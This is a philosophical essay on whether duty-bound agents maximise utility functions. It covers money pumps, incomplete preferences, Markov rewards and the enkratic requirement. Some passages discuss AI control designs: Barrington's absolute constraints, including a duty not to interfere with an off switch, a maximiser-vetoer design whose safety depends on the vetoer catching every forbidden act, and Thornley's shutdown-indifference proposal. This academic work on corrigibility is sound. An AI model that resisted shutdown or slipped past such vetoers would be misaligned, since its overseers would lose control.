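The rule also breaks Independence. Barrington shows this with a case in which Ronnie is pointing a revolver at Amber, with a bullet in exactly one of its hundred chambers. If the bullet is in the first chamber, pulling the trigger kills Amber, but not pulling it lets many other people die. If the bullet is in any other chamber, pulling the trigger only frightens her, and not pulling it does nothing. Ronnie has an absolute duty not to kill and no duty to save lives, though he values them.

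| | First chamber loaded (1%) | Another chamber loaded (99%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pull | Amber dies | Amber gets a fright |
| Don't pull | Many others die | Nothing happens |

If Ronnie knew that the first chamber was loaded, his duty would forbid him to pull the trigger, and if he knew that it was another chamber, he would have no reason to scare Amber. But he doesn't know, and the 1 per cent risk rounds to zero, so he ought to pull to save the others. By Independence, improving a lottery's outcome in either case should improve the lottery. Not pulling is better in both cases, but Ronnie still prefers to pull. Barrington finds this preference plausible for an absolutist, because only uncertainty removes the duty while leaving the lives at stake.

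Engineers often use a cruder rule, which caps the risk and maximises expected value within the cap. Shakerinava and colleagues point out that this rule violates both Continuity and Independence, and can require an agent to choose at random. Suppose the cap is 5 per cent, a plan with no risk yields 10, and a plan with a 10 per cent risk yields 100. The agent may not choose the risky plan outright, but if it tosses a coin to choose between the two, its overall risk is 5 per cent and its expected yield is 55. It is hard to believe that an agent respects a duty by tossing a coin to decide whether to run a risk it thinks too high.

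Barrington recommends absolute constraints for artificial agents mainly as a safeguard. If a machine concludes that it should kill millions of people, its designers have more reason to think that something has gone wrong with it than that they want those people dead. A constraint could also give the machine a duty not to interfere with anyone who presses its off switch, even if it prefers that nobody press it. One design he discusses combines a maximiser that proposes actions with a vetoer that blocks those with too much risk of violating a duty. The design's safety depends on the vetoer recognising every act that its designers meant to forbid.

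### The last apple

Utility theory also assumes that an agent's ranking of two options doesn't depend on what else is available. Amartya Sen gave a well-known counterexample in the 1990s. A dinner guest can take the only apple left in the basket ($y$) or take nothing ($x$). She takes nothing, because it is rude to take the last one. If the basket had held a second apple ($z$), she would have taken $y$. So she chooses $x$ from $\{x,y\}$ and $y$ from $\{x,y,z\}$. No single ranking gives both choices, since the first requires $x$ above $y$ and the second requires $y$ above $x$. Her choices violate contraction consistency, the condition that an option that is best in a large set is also best in any smaller set that contains it.

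The obvious repair is to describe the outcomes more fully, so that her choices fit a single ranking. "Taking the last apple" is then a different outcome from "taking one apple of two". She prefers taking one of two to having nothing, and having nothing to taking the last apple.

The philosopher John Broome noticed that this repair could excuse any circle of preferences, so that Transitivity would rule out nothing. He discussed Maurice, who would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him, and would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But offered only the mountains or home, Maurice picks the mountains, because staying at home would be cowardly. His preferences seem circular, but they aren't if "staying at home after turning down the mountains" counts as a separate outcome.

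He therefore proposed that we may treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The guest meets this condition if manners give her some reason to leave the last apple, and Maurice meets it if cowardice is worth avoiding. A guest fails it if she takes the red apple when the basket is on the left and the green one when it is on the right, but is indifferent between left and right.

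Under Broome's condition, the axioms alone can't show that someone is irrational. To decide whether the guest has violated them, we first have to decide whether her rule of manners gives her a reason, and we can't settle that using utility theory. A deontologist who thinks duties give reasons can usually redescribe the outcomes to satisfy the axioms, while someone who thinks they don't will call the same choices inconsistent.

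Redescribing outcomes can make even an agent that refuses all risk of a violation satisfy the axioms. If running such a risk is itself wrong, then "gaining one unit of good after running a risk" is a worse outcome than A, and the agent can rank it below B using finite numbers. The agent then never faces a mixture of A and C, because if it gains the unit of good by luck, it has already done wrong by running the risk. Armstrong's 1-or-0 function relies on the same redescription.

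But the theorem requires preferences over *all* lotteries, including some that nobody could ever offer. The guest must compare "taking the last apple" with "taking one apple of two", although no basket could give her that choice. The agent that avoids risk must compare B with a lottery between A and C that somehow carries no risk of C. We can ask people what they would prefer in such cases, but it isn't clear that they have an answer.

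### Duties with no common scale

Sartre described a student in occupied France who had to choose between joining the Free French in England and staying with his mother, who had nobody else. Suppose he feels bound to do each and can't rank the two duties. If he rated them equally, a small improvement to one option, such as a faster boat to England, would lead him to choose it. More likely he would still be unable to decide. He would prefer the fast boat to the slow one but have no preference between either and staying at home, so his preferences would violate Completeness.

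The dutiful counter can have the same problem with only one duty. "Count as many as you can" doesn't determine whether it should prefer 750 grains for certain or a 3/4 chance of 1,000, and may still not determine this if the certain yield rises to 751. The duty gives a complete ranking of certain yields, but the counter also needs an attitude to risk before it has a utility function.

Economists can represent incomplete preferences with a set of utility functions. The agent prefers one option to another only if every function in the set assigns it a higher value. Suppose one function assigns 10 to England and 5 to home, and another assigns 5 to England and 10 to home. If the faster boat adds 1 to England in each, England is higher by 11 to 5 in the first function and home is higher by 10 to 6 in the second, so the student still has no preference. According to *Desirability and the birth of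 incomplete preferences* (2015), theories of this kind came much later than the standard one, through the work of Bewley, Seidenfeld and others. They specify precisely what such an agent prefers, but not which option it will take when its functions rank the options differently.

### Whether a breach leads to a sure loss

The only consequence of breaking an axiom discussed so far is that the agent has no utility function, which may not trouble a deontologist. Money-pump arguments are meant to show that the agent can also be led into a sure loss. Suppose an agent really does prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and these preferences can't be explained away as Maurice's can. It starts with C and pays a coin to swap it for B, another to swap B for A, and a third to swap A for C. It then has C again and three fewer coins.

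An agent with lexical priorities is safe from this trap. It breaks only Continuity, and because its preferences are not cyclic, no series of trades it prefers can return it to its starting point with less. It can still bargain very badly. It would give up 10,000 grains to reduce the risk of a violation from two in a billion to one in a billion. The trade will almost certainly gain it nothing, but that isn't guaranteed, and the agent considers the trade fair.

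Incomplete preferences are harder to defend. Suppose the student has a place on the fast boat, and someone offers to let him stay at home instead. He has no preference between the two, so he may accept. Later someone offers him a place on the slow boat, and he may accept that too, since he has no preference between it and staying at home. He then ends up on the slow boat when he could have kept his place on the fast one. Barrington notes that the argument for Completeness is weaker than the others because an agent that violates it *may* end up worse off than it needed to be, but doesn't have to.

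Johan Gustafsson, whose *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) is the fullest defence of this style of reasoning, thinks the agent should not be open to the loss at all. One objection is that the student could protect himself by refusing the slow boat because he remembers giving up the fast one. Gustafsson replies that a rational agent's preferences between its current options shouldn't depend on what happened earlier. Home and the slow boat are the same two options whether or not the student ever had a place on the fast one.

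Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that the theorems people cite in this debate don't show that agents must maximise expected utility to avoid sure losses. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, for instance, is only about which preferences a utility function can represent, not about losses. An agent with incomplete preferences can avoid sure losses by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. Under this policy, the student may stay at home or take the fast boat, but he won't give up the fast boat and end up on the slow one. Adam Bales also rejected the argument that advanced artificial agents will maximise expected utility because they will avoid exploitation.

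Gustafsson's premise looks odd when applied to duties. People who keep promises let the past affect their choices, and few would call them irrational for it. Gustafsson could answer that breaking a promise is a different outcome from doing the same thing without having promised, and Broome's condition would allow this. But then the student might say that taking the slow boat after giving up the fast one is also a different outcome, since it makes his earlier trade pointless. A money pump can't settle whether that gives him a reason to choose differently.

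In 2025 Thornley developed a proposal that deliberately uses incomplete preferences. He would train artificial agents to have preferences between courses of events only when both end with the agent being switched off at the same time. Under further conditions, such an agent won't give anything up to delay or hasten its shutdown. He and his colleagues have trained some simple agents to choose this way. If a critic objects that sticking to a plan is irrational, Thornley can reply that a designer needs to know only whether the agent can do it.

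Ronnie is in a worse position than the student. Suppose a machine holds the revolver, with instructions not to fire. Ronnie prefers pulling the trigger, so he pays a coin to change the instructions. Someone then shows him where the bullet is. If it is in the first chamber, his duty requires him to change the instructions back, and if it is anywhere else, he wants to change them back to spare Amber the fright. Either way, he pays a second coin to restore the original instructions.

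Barrington replies that arguments of this kind show only that the agent ends up with a worse outcome than it could have had, and an absolutist doesn't judge acts by outcomes alone. The reply works when the agent gives something up to avoid violating a duty. It is less convincing here, because Ronnie would have violated no duty by leaving the instructions alone, and he gained nothing by paying his two coins. He also can't simply stick to his plan, as the student can, because if the bullet turns out to be in the first chamber, that means killing Amber for certain.

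Barrington has a stronger case against the prediction that advanced machines will learn to abandon their duties because the losses those duties cause reduce their reward. Whether machines learn this depends on what their trainers reward. If trainers punish a machine for running too great a risk of killing someone, even when nobody dies, the machine gains nothing by abandoning its duty to avoid such risks.

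If Ronnie looks ahead, he can keep his coins by refusing the first trade, but he then accepts a plan that he likes less. He could also pay to have the cylinder kept shut, since his duty leaves him free to save the others only as long as he doesn't know where the bullet is. For the same reason, he would pay the hermit to say nothing, whereas the dutiful counter paid the hermit to learn its duty.

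## Whether a utility function explains such an agent or only redescribes it

If the dutiful counter breaks none of the axioms, some utility function fits its preferences, but that function may have nothing to do with why it counts. A tide table can match the tides perfectly without affecting them, whereas trains match a railway timetable because drivers follow it. Anyone who asks whether the counter has a *genuine* utility function over grains presumably wants to know whether the function guides its counting, much as a timetable guides drivers.

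### A function for any behaviour

A function that merely fits is easy to find. Suppose we watch a counter from Monday to Friday, and it counts every day except Wednesday, when it rests. With C for counting and R for resting, its record is CCRCC, one of 32 possible records. Now define

$$u(h)=\begin{cases}1&\text{if } h=\text{CCRCC}\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The counter maximised $u$. The same method works for any finite record, however erratic, and this proves Armstrong's claim that every agent with finitely many decisions maximises some function. A stone that rests all week also maximises a function, the one that gives 1 to RRRRR.

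The argument is sound. Nobody can show from a finite record of behaviour alone that an agent maximises nothing, so a deontologist can't refute a utility theorist just by pointing to what dutiful people do.

We learn very little about the agent from the function, though. We can't use it to predict what the counter will do on Saturday, because many other functions fit the week equally well. One that rewards resting on Wednesdays and one that rewards resting every third day both fit, but they give different predictions for Saturday. A von Neumann–Morgenstern function also has to fit the agent's preferences among gambles, and the record contains no gambles.

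The argument also doesn't show that the counter maximises any particular function. It is trivial that the counter maximises something, but the claim that it maximises the number of grains it counts could easily be false. It would be false if the counter was free to count on Wednesday but rested instead, and the rest didn't help it count more later.

The philosopher Adrian Piper makes a similar complaint about theories of motivation in *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality*, a chapter of *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*. Followers of Hume usually put no limits on what a person can want for its own sake. Piper argues that we can then interpret any behaviour as maximising utility, by supposing that the person wanted whatever the behaviour achieved, so the theory covers everything but is empty. If we rule out some ends, the theory has content because some behaviour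 will fail to maximise utility, but it no longer covers everything people do.

Piper's example is Sylvester, who has to rank being a dentist, being a poet and making money. He decides that dentistry will make him richer and happier, but then finds himself writing poems, going to readings, publishing a little magazine and neglecting his practice. This troubles him, and he regrets in advance the dental work and the cruises he will miss. Piper rejects two replies that a defender of the theory could make. One is that Sylvester's priorities must have changed, but he clearly recognises that he is giving up happiness. The other is that his poetry isn't really action, but writing and publishing poems are actions if anything is. If one of these replies were always available, nobody could act against his own ranking.

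People make the same two replies about the reluctant counter, that it must really think counting best, since it counts, or that something compels it. Either could be true of a particular counter, but we would need evidence other than the counting itself. We would also need separate evidence for another reply Piper discusses, that unconscious desires explain the apparent exceptions. An unconscious wish to be poor would better explain Sylvester's conduct if he also kept forgetting to send out his bills.

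Piper argues against the claim that *everyone* always maximises utility. The argument does not apply to the model's use in free-market economics, or to the claim that the counter maximises grains, which rules out a great deal because it names a single end.

### Limiting what utility can depend on

We can also give the theory content by limiting what utility can depend on, for example to the state of the world at each moment. The function for CCRCC works only because it depends on everything the counter did that week.

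Suppose a watchman believes it is his duty to walk back and forth between two huts, and every hour he can either cross to the other hut or stay where he is. If a utility function gives each hour in the east hut a value of $a$ and each hour in the west hut a value of $b$, he does best to settle in whichever hut has the higher value. Crossing every hour maximises a function of this kind only if $a=b$, but then the function is constant and anything else he could do, such as staying in the east hut all night, maximises it too.

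If utility can also depend on acts, the difficulty disappears. A function that assigns 1 to each crossing and 0 to each hour he stays put makes the patrol the best option. Following any rule that picks one act for each state likewise maximises a function that assigns 1 to the act the rule picks and 0 to the others. But we can represent the rule this way only by writing it into the function.

Some limits remain even then. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied the numerical rewards that engineers use to train machines by trial and error. A reward is *Markov* if it depends only on the current state, the act and the state that follows. They asked whether such rewards could make every rule in a given *set* better than every rule outside it, or reproduce a given ordering of rules or of courses of events, rather than whether they could make one chosen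 rule best. They proved that each kind of task includes some examples that no Markov reward function can capture.

One of their examples requires an agent to choose one of two acts in one state and the other act in a second state. The reverse requirement, to choose the same act in both states, is a familiar duty. For example, a judge sentencing two equally guilty defendants may be strict or lenient but must treat them alike. Let $s_1$ and $l_1$ be the rewards for a strict and a lenient sentence in the first case, and $s_2$ and $l_2$ the rewards in the second.

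| First defendant | Second defendant | Does the judge do her duty? | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Strict | Yes | $s_1+s_2$ |
| Lenient | Lenient | Yes | $l_1+l_2$ |
| Strict | Lenient | No | $s_1+l_2$ |
| Lenient | Strict | No | $l_1+s_2$ |

The first two totals add up to $s_1+s_2+l_1+l_2$, and so do the last two, so the two fair policies can't both score higher than both unfair ones, whatever numbers we choose. If the reward may depend on history, we can easily solve the problem by giving the judge 1 in the second case for repeating her sentence from the first.

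Such cases aren't especially rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable rules for small environments, most with four states and three possible acts. In nearly every setting they tried, some sets had no suitable reward function, and a smaller share of sets had one as the acceptable rules became less alike. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives general conditions under which rewards can express three classes of task, including tasks with several objectives and tasks that involve an attitude to risk.

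Whether a dutiful agent maximises a utility function depends partly on what we allow as inputs to the function. The judge maximises one if we score her sentences together, but not if we score them one at a time.

### A summary of choices or a cause of them

Even a function that depends only on grains might just summarise the agent's choices. Behaviourists about preference think a utility function can do no more than this, while mentalists think it describes something real in the agent's mind. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, defend mentalism against the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, who made "the case for mindless economics" in 2008 and held that two economic theories are the same if they imply the same choices.

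On the behaviourist reading, the two counters have the same utility function. If each is offered 120,000 grains with a sieve or 80,000 by hand, each takes the sieve. If each also chooses between gambles on the number of grains by the expected number, then $u(n)=n$ summarises everything either of them chooses. The summary omits their beliefs about duty because those beliefs aren't choices.

A strict behaviourist also cannot ask whether counting is a subgoal. Calling it a subgoal means that the dutiful counter prefers counting *because* it wants to do its duty, so one attitude produces the other. If a preference is just a pattern of choices, we can say only that the two patterns occur together.

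A behaviourist could reply that the two counters' utility functions differ once we include choices about moral advice, since the dutiful counter pays the hermit to learn its duty and the reluctant one doesn't. But an observer sees only that one counter handed over a coin, listened, and went back to work. To describe what it bought, we need to know what it believed about its duty. Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, sides with the behaviourists but concedes that they must describe an agent's options to fit the agent's beliefs.

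Dietrich and List accuse the behaviourists of confusing the evidence for a theory with what the theory is about. Archaeologists dig up broken pots, but their theories are about how people lived. Similarly, choices could be our only evidence about preferences without being the same thing as preferences. Dietrich and List also argue that scientists normally accept the existence of whatever their best theories require. Few people doubt that electrons exist, though we can observe only their traces, such as tracks in a cloud chamber. Economists' best theories of decision-making require preferences and beliefs, so on this argument we should provisionally accept that these exist too.

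Dietrich and List illustrate the question with a version of Sen's dinner guest. The guest takes the medium apple when offered a large, a medium and a small one, but takes the small one if the large one is gone. He might be following a rule of politeness, seeking his host's approval, or acting on a complicated preference about apples in company. All three hypotheses can fit the same choices, but we could still find out which is true by asking him or by seeing what he does when the host leaves the room. They borrow the term *paramorphic* for a model that gets the choices right but not the process behind them, and *homeomorphic* for one that gets both right.

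This case for mentalism doesn't show that dutiful people have utility functions in their heads. Dietrich and List reject what they call the "maximization dogma", the assumption that a theory of behaviour must describe people as maximising a single function. Behaviour could turn out to come from a system of constraints instead. A mentalist might therefore conclude, with Nozick, that the cyclist who doesn't steal a bicycle has a goal and a rule, and that a single function covering both is only paramorphic.

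Thoma gives the best reason to doubt that preferences in decision theory explain the choices they fit. In her example, she drinks coffee one morning and tea the next. Her flatmate explains that she prefers the taste of coffee but wanted to stay calm for an important meeting on the second day. A decision theorist who wants one consistent ranking for both mornings has to describe the options in far more detail, including the caffeine, the meeting, and whether she would be using the last tea bag. The simpler attitudes her flatmate mentioned explain why she chose tea, while a preference for that whole combination explains almost nothing.

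A mentalist could answer that the agent weighs the simpler attitudes and arrives at an overall preference, which then causes the choice. Thoma sees no reason to think the weighing produces anything except the choice. She recommends treating the preferences in decision models as summaries of choices, and inferring the simpler attitudes from them. Treating preferences this way also lets economists use the same model for choices people make from impulse, obligation or calculation, and even for those of rats and pigeons.

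Thoma's objection applies differently to different agents. If the dutiful counter also keeps promises, spares turtles and rests on holy days, its ranking of outcomes will be detailed, and its sense of duty will explain much more than the ranking does. But if the reluctant counter's choices depend only on grains, its ranking will be simple, and its desire for more grains will be both the attitude that explains its choices and the preference that summarises them.

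A different objection is to the distinction itself. Dietrich and List rely on the idea that a state is probably a preference if it plays the role of one by moving the agent to act. *Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics* argues that claims about such roles reduce to claims about how an agent would respond to various inputs. If so, the mentalist and a behaviourist who considers enough hypothetical choices may not disagree about much. The counters would still differ, because one would stop if persuaded that it had no duty to count, and they would give different answers if asked why they count.

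The better reading may also depend on what we want decision theory for. Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, argues that mentalism is preferable for describing agents, but that we need behaviourism when we use the theory to say how they should choose. Behaviourism is attractive for that purpose partly because "maximise expected utility" then demands only consistent preferences. But Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Decision Theory and Rationality* reports an objection even to this use, that if utility only measures what an agent chooses, the theory can't restrict the agent's choices in situations it has never met. The dispute over the dutiful counter is about how to describe it, so Okasha's argument favours mentalism there.

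### Whether the ranking or the duty comes first

Moral philosophers have a parallel dispute about whether a ranking of outcomes explains anyone's duties. Consequentialisers can mechanically build a ranking that matches a rival theory's verdicts, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics including Nozick find the results gimmicky. The same method works for other theories. For example, we can "Kantianise" utilitarianism by declaring that an act shows proper respect for humanity exactly when it maximises pleasure, but few people would think this explains why pleasure matters.

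The charge matters only to earnest consequentialisers, who need an independent reason for their ranking. They appeal to people's special responsibility for their own conduct, and add that someone should blame herself more for breaking one promise than for letting two other people break theirs. Bernard Williams, who was not a consequentialist, also argued for this kind of responsibility. A ranking based on it isn't just a device for getting the right verdicts.

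A utility function might still get the explanation backwards. E. F. Carritt in 1928 and W. D. Ross in 1939 argued that if broken promises are bad, they are bad because it is wrong to break a promise. On this view, the badness can't explain the wrongness. Earnest consequentialisers reply that acts are right or wrong because of our reasons for doing them, and that those reasons come from our reasons to prefer one outcome to another.

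Christopher Howard raised a more specific problem in 2021. In his example, the mafia will kill five strangers unless you kill a sixth. The natural explanation of why you mustn't kill the sixth is that he has a kind of value that forbids using him as a mere means. According to Howard, a consequentialiser has to say instead that you ought to prefer not killing anyone yourself to saving the five, which sounds self-indulgent.

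The encyclopedia calls his reasoning fallacious, because one thing can derive from another through something in between. Perhaps the victim's value gives you a duty to respect him, this duty requires you to prefer the outcome in which you don't use him, and that preference makes the killing wrong. The consequentialiser says this differs from Kant's theory, because theories differ in what they say ultimately *makes* acts right, even if they share a deeper rationale. Similarly, a believer who thinks that God wills whatever produces the most pleasure isn't a utilitarian, because if she became convinced that God willed torture, she would have to say that torture was right.

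The reply is logically valid, but its middle step needs support. If respect for the victim already forbids killing him, the preference seems to add nothing, except for someone who already believes that an act can be right only because its outcome is preferable.

The same chain could describe the dutiful counter's psychology. The counter believes that duty requires a high count, the belief makes it prefer high counts, and the preference leads it to choose the sieve. In that case it really has a preference over outcomes, even though its belief about duty explains the preference. Alternatively, the belief might lead it to choose the sieve without first producing a preference.

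We might tell these possibilities apart by what the counter hopes for, since people have hopes about things they don't choose. A counter that prefers high counts will hope for dry weather and be glad if an easier stretch of sand washes ashore. One that only follows a rule will do its best in any weather and may not care how high the resulting count is.

### Signs of a real goal

If a goal is real, attributing it to an agent should at least shorten our description of what the agent does. Suppose a counter chooses between two methods on each of 1,000 mornings. A full list of its choices takes 1,000 binary digits. If it always picks the method that yields more, one sentence can replace the list, provided we know the yields. If it carelessly picks the worse method on 100 mornings, we also have to say which ones, which takes about 465 digits, still less than half the full list. If it decides by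 tossing a coin, no goal will shorten the list on average, although a utility function that gives 1 to its exact record of choices and 0 to every other record fits perfectly.

Both counters pass this test, but it can mislead us about the dutiful one. If we have only seen it count, "it wants grains" is shorter than "it wants to do its duty and believes that its duty is to count". The longer description starts to shorten the overall account only when the record includes other conduct, such as keeping promises when that meant counting fewer grains, or spending a week at the turtle nests because it doubted its duty. And "it does its duty" is short only because "duty" stands for everything the agent thinks it must do. If we had to list those things, we might save very little.

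A real goal should also help us predict choices in situations the agent hasn't yet faced. The function for CCRCC fails this test completely. A function over grains does well in ordinary cases, since it correctly predicts that both counters will adopt a faster counting machine. But suppose the islanders persuade both counters that nobody has a duty to count and everyone has a duty to guard the nests. The function predicts that both will keep counting. The reluctant counter, which already thought counting wrong, does keep counting, but the dutiful counter leaves to guard the nests.

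It seems best to define a "genuine" utility function by its ability to predict choices. An agent has a genuine utility function over something if the function describes a lasting feature of the agent, one that will keep producing choices that fit the function when circumstances and opinions change. By this standard, the reluctant counter has a genuine utility function over grains, but the dutiful counter doesn't. If the dutiful counter has one at all, it is over doing its duty.

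Abel and colleagues proved a similar result about rewards, that a task may have a suitable reward function in each of several environments even though no single function works in all of them. A function over grains fits the dutiful counter on a beach where its duty is to count them, and a function over nests fits it where its duty is to guard them, but neither function fits in both places.

A natural further requirement is that a goal affect what the agent decides, not just come up while it deliberates. The dutiful counter reasons from its duty to the need for a high count, and from there to the sieve. The reluctant counter only asks which method yields more grains. It may also think about the turtle eggs every morning, but that thought doesn't change its decision. Both counters' decisions depend on the number of grains, but only the dutiful counter's also depend on duty.

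Some decision theorists require more than a fit with the agent's choices. On what Thoma calls the standard view among philosophers, a preference is a judgement about what is best all things considered. A reluctant counter that thinks it has most reason to stop would then have no utility function over grains, even though such a function summarises its past choices and predicts its future ones. A counter that thinks counting is immoral but best on the whole would still have one.

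That seems too strict for explaining behaviour. Thoma points out that people often act intentionally and sensibly without forming any overall judgement, and an experienced counter probably uses its sieve without thinking. Some goals, such as falling asleep, are easier to achieve when the agent isn't thinking about them. Agents can also be wrong about their own goals. If a counter sincerely says that it is waiting for the right moment to stop, but has spent twenty years designing better sieves, that work is better evidence of its goal than what it says.

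## What full rationality requires of an agent that judges its goal wrong

Suppose the reluctant counter is possible. It believes that it should stop counting and could stop if it wanted to, but it keeps counting. Most people would call it irrational, but they could mean that it is bad at getting what it wants, that its attitudes don't fit together, or that it ignores good reasons to want something else. The first of these is plainly false.

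An agent can meet some of these standards and fail others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes a madman who wants above all to start a nuclear war and knows that pressing a button will do it. If he intends to press the button, he is efficient and his attitudes are coherent, yet hardly anyone would say he ought to press it. The entry also describes a man who wants health more than anything but intends, out of habit, to have a smoke. Smoking fits that intention but conflicts with most of what he wants, so whether he is coherent depends on how many of his attitudes we consider.

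### Efficiency in reaching given goals

Hume set the lowest standard, if he set one at all. He wrote in his *Treatise* that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger, or to prefer what one admits is a lesser good to a greater one. For Hume, a desire is unreasonable only if it rests on a false belief, as when someone wants a fruit he wrongly thinks delicious, or if it leads someone to choose means that won't work. Even then, strictly speaking, it is the belief that is unreasonable, not the desire. He would therefore find nothing unreasonable in the reluctant counter, as long as it was right about where the sand was and how to count it.

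Most later followers of Hume keep one requirement of rationality, that an agent take the means to its ends. The counter would violate it by counting with its fingers when it knew there was a sieve in the shed. If it met that requirement, it could be fully rational whatever it thought of its goal morally.

Bostrom stated his orthogonality thesis in terms of intelligence, not rationality, because he wanted to predict what powerful systems would do, and a system can be very powerful without being prudent or morally justified. He left open whether a fully rational agent must also be somewhat sensitive to objective reasons. His thesis therefore implies nothing about whether the reluctant counter is fully rational.

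Bostrom illustrated the difference with a man Derek Parfit invented. The man cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except for those that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. He has no strange beliefs about Tuesdays that would explain this, and when Tuesday comes, he minds the pain as much as anyone.

On Monday, the man's choices could fit the function

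$$u=-\sum_{d\neq\text{Tuesday}}\text{pain}(d),$$

which adds up the pain he expects on each future day $d$ and leaves out Tuesdays. If he ranks gambles by the expected value of this function, he satisfies all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. He is indifferent, for example, between 5 units of pain on Wednesday for certain and an even chance of 10 units or none. Any amount of pain on Tuesday adds nothing to the sum.

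Parfit still thought the man was irrational, because the fact that pain will come on a Tuesday is no reason to ignore it. He used such cases to argue against the view that all our reasons come from our desires. If that view were right, the man would have no reason on Monday to avoid Tuesday's agony, apart from any effect it had on other days.

Sharon Street, who thinks that an agent's reasons depend on its own evaluative attitudes, defended the man in 2009. She argued that we should imagine him in more detail before we call him irrational. Richard Chappell discusses two ways of doing this in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). In the first, the man's preferences change at midnight, so what he wants on Monday conflicts with what he wants on Tuesday. A clinic could charge him on Monday to move an operation from Wednesday to Tuesday, and charge him again after midnight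 to move it back. Street can accept that something is wrong with him, because his attitudes conflict over time, without accepting that he always had a reason to care about Tuesday.

Alternatively, the man could be indifferent to Tuesday's pain even on Tuesday. That departs from Parfit's description, and it makes it unclear whether he suffers at all, since minding a sensation seems to be part of what makes it painful. Chappell favours a third interpretation, which may be the hardest case for Street. The man screams on Tuesday like anyone else but, if asked at the time, would still stand by the schedule he chose. He suffers, and his considered preferences never change. Street would have to say that he is making no mistake, and many people will find that as hard to believe as Parfit did.

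Even if Street is right, her defence covers only coherent eccentrics, and not every reluctant counter is coherent. Parfit's man doesn't believe he ought to care about Tuesdays, but a counter that keeps counting when it thinks it has most reason to stop is acting against its own view of its reasons.

### Doing what one believes one ought to do

The philosopher John Broome stated the principle that such a counter violates. The enkratic requirement, named after the Greek word for self-control, is the proposed requirement of rationality to intend what one believes one ought to do. Leaving out some details, we can write it for the counter as

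$$\text{Rationality requires: } B(\text{I ought to stop})\rightarrow I(\text{stop}),$$

where $B$ stands for believing and $I$ for intending. In *Rationality Through Reasoning* (2013), Broome added that the agent must also believe that whether it does the thing depends on whether it intends to. A counter that thinks it is in the grip of a compulsion, and would go on counting whatever it intended, doesn't violate the requirement.

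The "ought" in this requirement refers to what the agent should do all things considered. A counting agent can therefore satisfy the requirement even if it thinks counting is immoral, as long as it thinks counting is still best overall. It violates the requirement only if it thinks it ought overall to stop and doesn't intend to.

The arrow in the formula lies inside the scope of "requires", so the requirement rules out a combination of attitudes but doesn't specify which one the agent should change. The counter could comply by deciding to stop or by persuading itself that counting was never wrong. Niko Kolodny objected to principles of this form in 2005, pointing out that nobody can sensibly reason "I don't intend to stop, so it isn't true that I ought to". Broome can reply that the formula only describes which combinations are irrational, and that good reasoning is a separate question. If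 the counter can still see crushed turtle eggs in its sieve, it would have to ignore evidence to drop its belief, which is irrational for a different reason.

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith defended the related principle that anyone unmoved by their own moral judgement is practically irrational. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, calls such views conditional internalism. They link moral judgement to motivation only in agents that meet some condition, such as being practically rational or psychologically normal.

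Smith based this on an account of what it means to judge an act right. Roughly, if the counter judges it right to stop, it believes that it would want itself to stop if it were fully rational, that is, if it knew all the relevant facts and had reasoned well about them. If it believes this but has no desire to stop, its desires don't match its own view of what they should be.

Broome's principle requires an agent to intend to do what it judges it ought to do overall, while Smith's requires only that the agent have some motivation to act on its moral judgements. A reluctant counter can therefore satisfy either principle while violating the other.

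| What the counter believes | Does it have any wish to stop? | Broome's requirement | Smith's requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting is immoral but best overall | Yes | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| Counting is immoral but best overall | No | Satisfied | Violated |
| Counting is immoral, and it ought overall to stop | Yes | Violated | Satisfied |
| Counting is immoral, and it ought overall to stop | No | Violated | Violated |

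All four counters can satisfy every axiom of utility theory, since each can bet consistently on grains whatever it believes or feels about counting. The axioms require an agent's preferences to be consistent with one another, but not with its beliefs about what it ought to do.

This works even if we don't treat preferences as dispositions to choose. If preferring an option means judging it better, the last two counters don't prefer counting, but each then has two rankings. Its choices fit $u(n)=n$, where $n$ is the number of grains, and its judgements might fit $v(n)=-n$, since every extra grain puts more eggs at risk. Both rankings satisfy the axioms, though they put every pair of unequal tallies in opposite orders. No axiom requires an agent's choices to match its judgements, so anyone who thinks they should match needs a separate principle such as Broome's.

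### Huckleberry Finn's bad conscience

The enkratic requirement gives an agent's judgement much authority, and some judgements don't deserve it. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn travels down the Mississippi with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck has grown up believing that helping a slave escape is stealing, and he feels guilty towards Jim's owner, who has done Huck no harm. He sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in. But when two men looking for runaways ask whether the man on his raft is white or black, Huck says "white", and afterwards he thinks he was too weak to do right.

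Nomy Arpaly argued that Huck deserves credit for what he did, and wasn't just lucky that his weakness did some good. His time with Jim has given him every reason to see Jim as a person and a friend. On her view, he responds to those reasons even though he has never thought to count Jim's humanity as a reason.

Arpaly made a similar claim about rationality. One of her examples is Emily, a chemistry doctoral student who believes she should finish her degree. Emily is restless and unhappy, and has plenty of evidence that the work doesn't suit her, but she never considers that evidence when she deliberates. One day she quits, and scolds herself for being weak. Arpaly thinks leaving may have been more rational than staying, because Emily's judgement that she should stay was only one of her beliefs, and a badly supported one, while much of what she knew and wanted favoured leaving.

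This objection is convincing against the idea that an agent should always follow its judgement, but less damaging to the enkratic requirement, which prohibits only the mismatch. Arpaly allowed that someone who acts against her best judgement isn't perfectly rational. Emily would have done better still if she had noticed her unhappiness, concluded that she ought to leave, and left. Huck would have done better if he had seen that slavery was wrong. So an agent can be more rational for acting against its judgement without being fully rational.

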